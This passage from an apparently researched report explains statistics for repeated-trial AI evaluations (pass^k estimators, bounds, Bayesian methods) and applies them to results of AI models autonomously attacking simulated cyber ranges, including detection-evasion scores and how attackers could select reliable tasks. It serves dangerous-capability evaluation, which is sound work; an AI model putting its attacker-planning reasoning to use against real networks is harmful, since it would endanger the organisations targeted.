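If k equals n, the first failure reduces the estimate to zero. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this version as its direct measure of reliability, counting the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. That share can be informative over many tasks, but on one task the only possible scores are 0% and 100%. With fewer than k trials, the formula is undefined. No other unbiased estimator exists either, because the expected value of any estimate based on n trials is a polynomial in p of degree n or less, which can't equal p^k for every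 p when k is larger than n.

Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the unbiased estimate:

If an AI attempts a task in n independent trials, each with probability p of success, and succeeds in c of them, then C(c, k) / C(n, k) is an unbiased estimate of pass^k for any k up to n. The variance of this estimate is Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), summed from r = 1 to r = k, where r is the number of trials that two sets of k trials have in common.

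The part in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k trials have exactly r trials in common. Two such sets contain 2k − r different trials, so the probability that both are free of failures is p^(2k − r). If they had no trials in common, it would be p^(2k). The difference between these two probabilities is the extra variance from using the same r trials in both sets.

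With ten trials and k = 8, any two sets share at least six trials. The 45 sets are therefore close to being copies of one another, and averaging them removes little of the noise. At a true success rate of 80%, the variance is 0.090. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 30 percentage points, for a quantity whose true value is 17%. More trials make the sets overlap less:

| Trials | Standard deviation of estimated pass^8, if p is 80% |
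|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points |
| 20 | 18 points |
| 40 | 11 points |
| 100 | 7 points |

With ten trials, the plug-in estimate has a slightly smaller standard deviation (29 points), but its typical error is larger (31 points) once its bias is included. The choice between the two estimators matters less than the number of trials.

### Intervals for a single task

The variance formula depends on the true p, which is unknown, so evaluators substitute c/n. When every trial succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the evaluator knew p with certainty.

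*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same problem with the usual error bars for an average score. These bars rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. In small samples, the bars can shrink to nothing or extend past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of tests with known success rates. Even with 100 results per test, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

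They recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that behaves sensibly near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian one. A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, covers the true rate at least as often as it promises, at the cost of being wider than necessary. Common statistics software calculates all three. (The simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which is also the starting assumption of the Bayesian method, so its good performance there is partly built in.)

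An evaluator can turn any of these intervals for p into an interval for pass^k by raising both ends to the power k. The confidence level stays the same because p^k rises with p. For eight successes in ten trials, the Wilson interval for p runs from 49% to 94%, so the interval for pass^8 runs from 0.3% to 63%.

For a dangerous capability, the upper end of the interval usually matters more. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on that side, allows a pass^8 as high as 74% here. Ten trials with two failures therefore do very little to rule out that the model usually succeeds eight times in a row.

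### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a model succeeds in twelve trials out of twelve, as happened in one real test of a multi-stage cyberattack. Both estimators then give 100% for every k up to twelve, and a bound is far more informative. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in n trials is p^n. The lowest p that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

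p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

For twelve trials the bound is 78%. Raising that to the tenth power gives a lower bound on pass^10 of only 8%.

Combining the two steps gives a lower bound on pass^k of 0.05^(k/n) when all n trials succeed. If k equals n, the bound is 5% regardless of the number of trials. For example, a model that succeeds in all 20 trials of a Thinkingbox task gets an estimated pass^20 of 100% on that task, but the lower bound is only 5%.

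To find how many failure-free trials it takes to show that pass^k is at least some target, set the bound equal to the target or more and take logarithms. This gives k·ln(0.05)/n ≥ ln(target). Both logarithms are negative, so rearranging gives

n ≥ k · ln(0.05) / ln(target).

For a pass^10 of at least 50%, the evaluator needs at least 10 × 2.996/0.693 = 43.2 trials without a failure, which rounds up to 44.

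| k | Pass^k at least 10% | At least 50% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 22 | 68 | 143 |
| 10 | 14 | 44 | 135 | 285 |
| 20 | 27 | 87 | 269 | 569 |

A model that succeeds 99% of the time has a pass^10 of 90%, but it has only a 64% chance of completing 44 trials without a failure. The evaluator can allow for some failures by planning a longer test. Showing with 95% confidence that pass^10 is at least 50% takes 44 trials with no failures, 69 with at most one, or 92 with at most two.

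The evaluator has to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before starting, though. An evaluator who plans to run 44 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 69 has given the model two chances to pass. A model whose pass^10 is exactly 50% would then have about a 7% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

Showing that pass^k is low takes much less work than showing that it is high, provided the model fails often. Four or fewer successes in ten trials are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that pass^10 is below 3%. Pass^k falls steeply as the success rate per trial drops, so even a rough estimate of a low success rate can rule out a high pass^k. Models that fail only occasionally are harder to assess.

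### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach in place of pass@k, which it reports is very noisy when k approaches the number of trials. Its default is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After c successes in n trials, the updated distribution for the success rate p is Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c), whose mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2).

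Averaging p^k over this curve gives the probability that the next k trials all succeed. After eight successes in ten trials, the probability that the next eight all succeed is 17%. If all n trials succeeded, the average simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), so after twelve successes in twelve trials, the probability that the next ten all succeed is 13/23, or 57%.

| Method | 8 of 10 trials, pass^8 | 12 of 12 trials, pass^10 |
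|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | 2.2% | 100% |
| Plug-in estimate | 17% | 100% |
| Bayesian average, uniform prior | 17% | 57% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0.3% to 63% | 6% to 100% |
| 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | 0.2% to 82% | 5% to 100% |
| 95% Bayesian interval, uniform prior | 0.3% to 61% | 6% to 98% |

These intervals are two-sided, so their lower ends for the perfect record are a little below the one-sided bound of 8%. The three kinds of interval are broadly similar and all very wide, but the single-number estimates differ greatly.

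The 57% depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior treats every value of p as equally likely, but it puts most of its weight on low values of p^10, with only a 7% chance that pass^10 is above 50%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and gives 74% for the same perfect record.

A prior can also include results from an earlier model. Hariri and colleagues tested this by simulating eight models and their slightly changed successors. A few old trials helped rank the successors when new trials were scarce. With 16 old trials per question, the ranking eventually became worse than one that ignored the old results.

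This is a bigger danger when assessing threats, because new models are usually more capable than old ones. Suppose the previous model succeeded in four trials out of ten, and the evaluator counts those results as prior evidence about a new model that has succeeded in twelve out of twelve. Including the old results lowers the estimated chance of ten more successes from 57% to 6%, even though the new model hasn't failed a trial.

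Hariri and colleagues also found that rankings of models by pass^k stabilized more slowly than rankings by average score. But their reference ranking was based on average scores, which gave the average an advantage. Their result is a good reason to rank models by average score, but it has little bearing on a threat that requires k successes.

A lower or upper bound that needs no prior is better for checking a result against a threshold fixed in advance, because a developer and a regulator can agree on it without first agreeing on what they expected. The Clopper-Pearson bound is worth its extra width for this purpose. A Bayesian average is more useful as an input to a larger calculation, which needs one probability for the next k attempts and can't use an interval as easily. It is also better for a test that stopped early or ran longer than planned, because for a given prior the updated distribution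 depends only on the results. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian average should state the prior and show what a second one would give.

### When trials are expensive

A trial on a large simulated network may take days, so running 44 of them may not be feasible. The evaluator can still work out beforehand what each possible result would show. Suppose the budget covers twelve trials and the threat needs ten successes in a row. Nine or fewer successes would show, at 95% confidence, that pass^10 is below 50%. With ten or more, pass^10 could still be above 50%, but even twelve successes would not confirm that it is.

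Twelve trials can therefore rule out a high pass^10 but cannot prove one. That may be enough for a safety decision if the developer has agreed to add safeguards whenever the test fails to rule out the danger. Under this rule, the developer will sometimes add safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^10 of 11%, but would still get ten or more successes in twelve trials 56% of the time.

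The evaluator can save trials by stopping once the outcome is settled. In the twelve-trial plan, a third failure limits the model to nine successes, so the remaining trials can't change the conclusion. A plan that requires a perfect record can end at the first failure. Stopping for this reason doesn't lower the confidence level, but adding trials after a disappointing result does.

If the budget covers fewer than k trials, the evaluator has to calculate an interval for p and raise its endpoints to the power k. This relies entirely on the assumption that the success rate stays the same from one attempt to the next, since no run of k attempts has tested it. Whichever method the evaluator uses, the published result should include n, c and k. A reader who knows that eight of ten trials succeeded can calculate every figure in the table above, but a reader who sees only "pass^8 = 2.2%" could easily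 misread it in the same way as in *AgentWorld*.

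## Combining results from tasks of different difficulty

Most tests contain many tasks, and a model may solve some almost every time and others almost never. The evaluator should therefore estimate pass^k for each task separately and then average the estimates. If the evaluator instead averages the success rates first and raises that average to the power k, the result is lower than the average pass^k whenever the tasks differ in difficulty.

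Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of trials overall. If its success rate is 60% on every task, its pass^8 is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. If it always solves half of the tasks and solves the rest 20% of the time, it still averages 60%, but its pass^8 is about 50%.

| How the model averages 60% | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| 80% on half of the tasks, 40% on the rest | 8.4% | 99% |
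| 100% on half, 20% on the rest | 50% | 92% |
| 100% on six tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

For an average success rate m, pass^k lies between m^k and m. It equals m^k when all tasks are equally hard, and m when the model solves each task either always or never. Varying difficulty raises pass^k above m^k because the curve p^k bends upward, which is also why the plug-in estimate is too high. Tasks the model solves more reliably raise the average of p^k by more than the less reliable ones lower it.

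The chance of eight successes is 1.7% if each attempt is at a new task drawn at random, and 50% if all eight attempts are at the same randomly drawn task. A pass^8 figure for a whole benchmark normally refers to the second case.

An agent's average success rate and pass^k also depend on how often each task comes up. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that comes up three times in four, and 80% of the time on one that comes up once in four. Its average success rate is 35% and its pass^8 is 4.2%. If the two tasks were equally common, the same agent would average 50% with a pass^8 of 8.4%. An evaluator who knows how often a threat would involve each task should weight the tasks by those frequencies when averaging.

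### What the pass^8 of tau-bench implies about its tasks

On tau-bench's retail tasks, Yao and colleagues measured a pass^8 of close to 25% for gpt-4o. If the tasks had all been equally hard, the model's average success rate of 61% would have given a pass^8 of 0.61^8, or about 2%. The model must therefore have solved some of the tasks nearly every time.

A task that the model solves 80% of the time has a pass^8 of only 17%, and harder tasks have a lower one. By a rough calculation, the model's success rate must have been above 80% on at least 15% of the tasks for the average pass^8 to reach 25%. The model also can't have been certain to solve more than a quarter of the tasks, because those alone would have pushed the average above 25%.

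While building the benchmark, Yao and colleagues ran an earlier model, gpt-4-turbo, at least 40 times on each retail task. Its success rate varied widely across tasks. They then looked for mistakes in the tasks it rarely or never solved. Tasks that required more changes to the database were harder, which explains some of the remaining variation.

### Attackers who can choose their tasks

The pass^8 of 50% in the third row of the table doesn't describe any actual task. An attacker who can stick to the reliable half of the tasks will succeed eight times in a row, while one whose plan depends on a task from the other half has about a one in 390,000 chance of doing so.

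The attacker needs only a few trials to find out which tasks are reliable. If the model solves a task on the first trial, there is an 83% chance that the task belongs to the reliable half. If it also solves the task on the second trial, the chance rises to 96%.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that consistently succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is much easier to manage than one that has a 60% chance of succeeding on any task. A company can give the first agent the tasks it handles well and keep people on the others. This consistency makes a dangerous capability more worrying, because an attacker can divide up the work in the same way.

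Some steps can't be avoided, though, and a model may be weak at only one kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents three times each on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category, 11 of them didn't get any task right on all three attempts, and the best agent had a pass^3 of 11%. If a plan required a step like that, high scores in the other categories wouldn't make up for the weakness.

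A useful report gives the number of tasks the model solved in every trial, in some trials and in none. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* sorts tasks in a similar way. But evaluators should be careful about singling out the best-looking tasks after only a few trials. If 20 tasks all had a true success rate of 60% and each got five trials, the model would have an 80% chance of solving at least one of them every time. Evaluators could correct for this by running new trials on the tasks they selected.

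### How consistent recent models are

Three studies from 2026 measured repeated success on a fairly large scale.

| Study | Tasks | Trials per task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, February | 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks | 5 | 15 |
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, February | 500 coding tasks | 10 | 3, each in two harnesses |
| Li and colleagues, August | 507 business tasks | 20 | 18 |

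The coding study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automated tests. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% in one of the harnesses and had a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%. Devstral 2 averaged 63.5% and had a pass^5 of 49.1%, compared with 10% for equally hard tasks. These models are well behind today's best, so the gap between the actual and equal-difficulty pass^5 is more informative than the scores.

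Li and colleagues tested much newer models on the Thinkingbox benchmark. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved in all 20 trials | In some trials | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average. GPT-6 Astra solved 46% of the tasks in all 20 trials and Kimi-K3 only 13%, but Kimi-K3 solved 94% of them at least once, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra. If these were steps in an attack, Kimi-K3 would be the more dangerous model where one success is enough, and GPT-6 Astra where the attacker needs 20 in a row. (The pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues publish are mostly a little higher than these shares, because they use the plug-in estimate.)

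It is harder to say whether consistency has kept pace with capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found moderate gains in overall reliability on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark. Outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated trials of a task end the same way, was low for all the models, and smaller models often did at least as well as larger ones.

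Pass^k may have risen despite that finding, because a model that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score. If a model goes from failing every trial to succeeding 70% of the time on every task, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.16, while its pass^8 rises from zero to 5.8%. The score also depends on the number of trials. With five trials per task, a model with a 50% chance of success on every trial would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero. An early preprint of the study misstated the consistency calculation, so the conference version is the better source for the study's numbers.

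Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Rabanser and colleagues didn't test, look more consistent on Thinkingbox. Dividing the share of tasks solved in all 20 trials by pass@1 gives the chance that a model that solves a task on the first trial also solves it on the next 19. That chance is 19% for GPT-5.2, 39% for GPT-5.4, 71% for Claude Opus 5 and 78% for GPT-6 Astra. The trend isn't smooth, since GPT-5.6 Sol is at only 26%, and these figures all come from one benchmark. But they are a good reason not to assume that the strongest models are still as erratic as earlier ones.

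Ranking agents by average success and by repeated success can give different orders even at k = 2. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a dashboard for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, lists one agent with an average success rate of 65.4% and an outcome consistency of 0.31, and another with 59.2% and 0.65. From these figures, pass^2 works out to about 44% for the first agent and 48% for the second. With only 26 tasks, the difference in pass^2 could easily be chance, but the first agent no longer has the six-point lead it had on average success.

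Training can also make a model more consistent without teaching it to solve many new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. On bank-support tasks its average rose from 48% to 62%, although it got worse on 28 of the 104 tasks. Across the whole benchmark its pass@20 barely changed, so the training had mostly made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. An attacker could train an open model in the same way, so its pass^k may not stay as low as it was at release.

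### What varies between trials

Pass^k covers only the kinds of variation the evaluator allows. On tau-bench, with the agent at temperature 0, the variation probably came mostly from the simulated customer's wording. On Thinkingbox, the customer's first message was always the same, but the agent's choices and the customer's later wording varied. The coding study had no customer whose wording could vary.

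A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0, because tiny rounding differences sometimes change which word it picks. These differences can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran one model ten times on the same 500 tasks at temperature 0, and its score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

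In two of these temperature-0 trials, the model had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then in one trial it decided to search for a piece of code, and in the other to check the source code. The first decision led it to search a single file, and it put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second led it to search a whole directory, and it succeeded.

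Temperature 0 can also make a model less capable. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral 2 did equally well at both settings. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to get more consistent results may underestimate a dangerous capability, because an attacker will use whichever setting works best.

Repeating an identical task also leaves out changes that a real attacker would meet. Rabanser and colleagues tested some of these separately. They reworded each task's instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned. Most models handled the failures and new formats well. Rewording caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search.

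Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time against the only network configuration tested, and 60% of the time against another that is common in practice. Its pass^8 is 66% on the first and 1.7% on the second. If the attacker's eight targets all run the same software with the same settings, repeated trials on one copy are a fair test. If they differ, the evaluator should treat each configuration as a separate task and multiply the success rates for the configurations the attacker would face.

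### Failures that arrive together

Multiplying success rates assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested this with pairs of AI agents working on 6,000 missions. When both agents in a two-step chain used the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent.

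The effect on a forecast depends on what the plan requires:

| Requirement | If failures were independent | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38% | 60% |
| At least one agent succeeds | 85% | 64% |

Multiplying the rates would underestimate the chance of success for a plan that needs both agents and overestimate it for a plan that uses the second agent as a backup. Models from different companies also tended to fail together, though less strongly. In the weakest case, the odds of one agent failing were about 18 times higher when the other had failed.

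For repeated trials of one task, shared hidden conditions can only raise pass^k above p^k, as the example of the fast and slow server showed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts task difficulty as one of these conditions, which also explains why tau-bench's pass^8 was 25% instead of 2%. The paper recommends treating a large gap between pass^k and p^k as a warning that the trials may not be independent. An evaluator who sees one should first calculate pass^k separately for each task. If the gap remains within single tasks, something other than difficulty is linking the trials.

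Multiplying success rates can also overestimate the chance that every attempt in a real attack works, because one attempt can make the next one harder. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of breaking into each of two companies, but a break-in at the first prompts the second to fix the flaw, which cuts the chance there to 30%. The chance of breaking into both is then 18%, while multiplying the original rates gives 36%. Trials that each start from a clean reset can't reveal this effect.

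### Error bars across tasks

An average over tasks is uncertain for two reasons. Each task gets a limited number of trials, and the test contains only some of the tasks that matter. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate is

V/M + W/(M·n),

where M is the number of tasks, n is the number of trials per task, V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p). Running more trials shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

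In one simulation of 20 tasks with 20 trials each, every task's success rate was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of almost three. That figure would be about right for a test with 400 different tasks and one trial of each. With only 20 tasks like these, even an unlimited number of trials would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points.

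The same mistake would be worse on a larger test. Counting each of Claude Opus 5's 10,140 trials on Thinkingbox as a separate task would give its average score a standard error of 0.5 points, while Li and colleagues report 1.9 points.

For pass^k, the same reasoning applies to each task's p^k. If success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the true average pass^8 is 11%, and a test with 20 tasks has a standard error of at least 4.8 points. Adding tasks makes the average more precise, but each task needs at least k trials for an unbiased estimate of pass^k, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to balance the number of tasks against the number of trials per task.

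The task-level bootstrap, which Li and colleagues use, is a simple way to get the error bars right. A program draws 507 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 507 in the benchmark, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 20 trials of each task it draws, recalculates the score, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. For Claude Opus 5's average success rate, the interval runs from 62.8% to 70.2%.

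All of this assumes that the tasks are a sample from a larger group. If the five tasks in the test are examples of what attackers might try, variation between tasks is usually the largest source of error. But if a plan consists of exactly those five tasks, the only error comes from the limited number of trials. Five closely related tasks, such as attacks on the same program, provide less information than five independent ones. Running more trials can't correct for leaving out the tasks an attacker would choose.

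When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one model solved on every run and the other did not. If a new model gains 12 such tasks and loses three, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

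## Judging whether a model can complete a multi-stage attack

The best evidence on whether an AI model can carry out a whole cyberattack comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model works through every stage by itself. In April 2026, one model completed the attack on one of these ranges in three of ten trials. No earlier model had completed it. By November, two newer models were completing a harder attack in every trial that ran to the end.

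Each trial covers the whole attack, so pass^k matters only for a threat that requires several complete attacks in a row.

### Completed steps and completed attacks

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from AISI, describes the institute's first two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, with the goal of stealing data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks are small and undefended, and each trial starts after the attacker has gained access.

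AISI has published different estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert, with 14 hours in the paper and 20 hours in its April 2026 post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The post reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten trials and an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. Since the three successful trials account for 96 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

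The average number of steps a model completes is a poor guide to how often it completes the whole attack. A model that always got stuck after step 22 would average 22 steps and never complete the attack. A model that completed the whole attack in 69% of its trials and no steps in the rest would have the same average.

Steps also differ in how much work they take. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run on The Last Ones completed 22 steps, or 69%. According to the paper, those steps correspond to about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need, so more than half of the work remained.

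A model that fails early in a chain also leaves its ability to carry out the later steps untested. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the Cooling Tower range and could not complete it. AISI warned against concluding from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. An evaluator who wants to know about the later steps has to test them separately, from a prepared starting point.

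### Results from April to December 2026

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later saved version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which introduced a third, harder range.

| Published | Model | Range | Successes | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
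| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 71% | 0.8% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 97% | 17% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 71% | 0.8% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 71% | 0.8% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 100% | 100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | 100% |
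| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns are unbiased estimates. With three successes in ten trials, one of the 120 possible sets of three trials contains only successes and 35 contain only failures, so pass^3 is 1/120 and pass@3 is 85/120.

In April, an attacker who could try a network like The Last Ones three times, and lost nothing by failing, had a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. In May that chance rose to 97%. A plan that required three such intrusions without a failure had less than a 1% chance of success in April and a 17% chance in May.

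That twentyfold rise in pass^3 is partly an artifact of the small number of attempts, because doubling a success rate multiplies pass^3 by eight. The 95% Wilson interval for pass^3 runs from 0.1% to 22% for three successes in ten, and from 3% to 58% for six. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would have finished at least three successes ahead about 13% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one couldn't, and this is better evidence of a real improvement.

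With only ten trials, the result of a single trial can change the estimates a good deal. gentic.news had earlier reported two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, which would give a pass@3 of 53% and an estimated pass^3 of zero.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built a weak route into its earlier ranges for the models to find, but did not build one into Zero Energy. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the range as a test of whether models can discover an attack path by themselves. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no further guidance.

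The range took five months to build. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

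If a model succeeds in all twelve trials, the lower bound on its pass^10 is still only 8%. Showing a pass^10 of at least 50% would take 44 trials without a failure, which would cost roughly $7,400 in model use at $168 a run. Setting up the network for each trial would add to that, but the price of the model is no longer a strong reason to stop at twelve.

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as unrelated to the test. Excluding that run is reasonable and leaves eleven successes in eleven trials, which puts the lower bound on the success rate at 76%. Counting it as a failure would reduce the bound to 66%. Evaluators should publish both figures when this happens, because longer runs are more exposed to faults, and a run may be long because the model is struggling.

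### Separate tasks and chained tasks

AISI also tests models on separate hacking tasks, where the model must find and exploit weaknesses in one self-contained system. In May, these tasks included six that AISI estimated would each take a human expert more than eight hours. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth as well after AISI lifted a limit on computation.

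Both models failed much more often on the ranges than their scores on the separate tasks would suggest. Mythos Preview failed four times in ten on The Last Ones and seven times in ten on Cooling Tower, and GPT-5.5 failed seven times in ten on The Last Ones. A lack of compute doesn't explain the gap, because the models could use up to forty times as much on a range as on a separate task.

Part of the explanation is that a test of separate tasks can't detect small failure rates. A 60% chance of completing 32 equally hard steps requires a success rate of 98.4% per step. An evaluator who tested one such step ten times would record a perfect score 85% of the time. Three successes in ten corresponds to a failure rate of 3.7% per step, which is nearly as hard to spot.

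Unlike the separate tasks, the ranges also require a model to decide what to do next without being given the next problem, remember what it found hours earlier and notice when it has reached a dead end. The Last Ones is also longer than any of the separate tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours.

The gap remained when Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra later in the year. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes 22 short, well-defined challenges in three areas and CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of ten long attack scenarios.

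| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate challenges: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Separate challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: average success | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, and that 90% is close to the relevant number for an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker who needs repeated success depends on pass^k, which can't be calculated from the 90% and the model's 59% average success rate. If the nine scenarios were equally hard, the model would have solved each of them 66% of the time, and its pass^8 over all ten would be 3%. If it always solved five scenarios, solved a sixth 90% of the time and hardly ever solved the rest, its pass^8 would be 54%. Irregular would have to publish the results for each scenario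 to narrow that range.

GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy in all eleven finished trials, but it never solved one of Irregular's ten scenarios. Its budget and tools may have differed between the two evaluations, but the contrast still illustrates why we can't infer from repeated success on one range how success varies from one network to another.

Models don't always score higher on separate tasks than on long scenarios. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests models on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, or 38%, well below its average on the long scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. So separate tasks overstate how well a model performs on a chain when they are about as hard as the chain's steps, as AISI's seem to have been, and may understate it when they are much harder.

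*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026), an academic benchmark, found the same weakness in long attacks. It tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks that involve spreading through a network from an initial foothold, and 46.3% when the researchers gave it more specific hints.

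The researchers ran each system three times independently and observed instability between runs, as well as failures partway through multi-step attacks. Their charts show the average and the range from the best run to the worst, which is good practice when there are too few runs for a useful estimate of pass^k. The curves for average performance are labelled "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but an average over three runs estimates what is usually called pass@1. Reading the 31.7% as the chance of at least one success in three runs would underestimate the model.

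### What the ranges leave out

None of AISI's published ranges had anyone defending the network. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts, so the model could set off alarms for fifteen hours and still succeed. AISI also imposed no penalty on the earlier ranges for actions that would have triggered an alert.

The ranges therefore measure an attack in which the model can retry failed steps almost freely. For a group that needs to stay hidden, the relevant figure is the share of trials that succeed without raising an alarm, which the twelve-out-of-twelve result doesn't measure.

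Speed matters more once there are defenders. Suppose a security team has a 2% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, whatever the intruder is doing. A 15.4-hour attack would then go unnoticed 73% of the time and a 42.6-hour attack 42% of the time. If a plan needed three unnoticed intrusions, the chances would be 39% and 8%. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra have equally perfect records on Zero Energy, but by this calculation the faster model would be about five times as likely to carry out the plan. (A model that works faster may also be noisier, which would reduce its advantage.)

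Some tests did include evasion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of Irregular's evasion challenges, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it improved in every other area. Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built had antivirus software, decoy systems or an operator who reacted to suspicious behaviour. The AI systems sometimes altered their attacks to get past these defences, but they also walked into decoys and left warning signs. It would be wrong to multiply the 52% by a success rate from a cyber range, because the challenges aren't a sample of the moments at which an intruder might be caught. Still, these results suggest that a score that ignores detection leaves out the part of an attack at which these models are least reliable.

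Zero Energy was also easier to get into than AISI intended. A network configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models had no passwords, but they in effect began with a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold.

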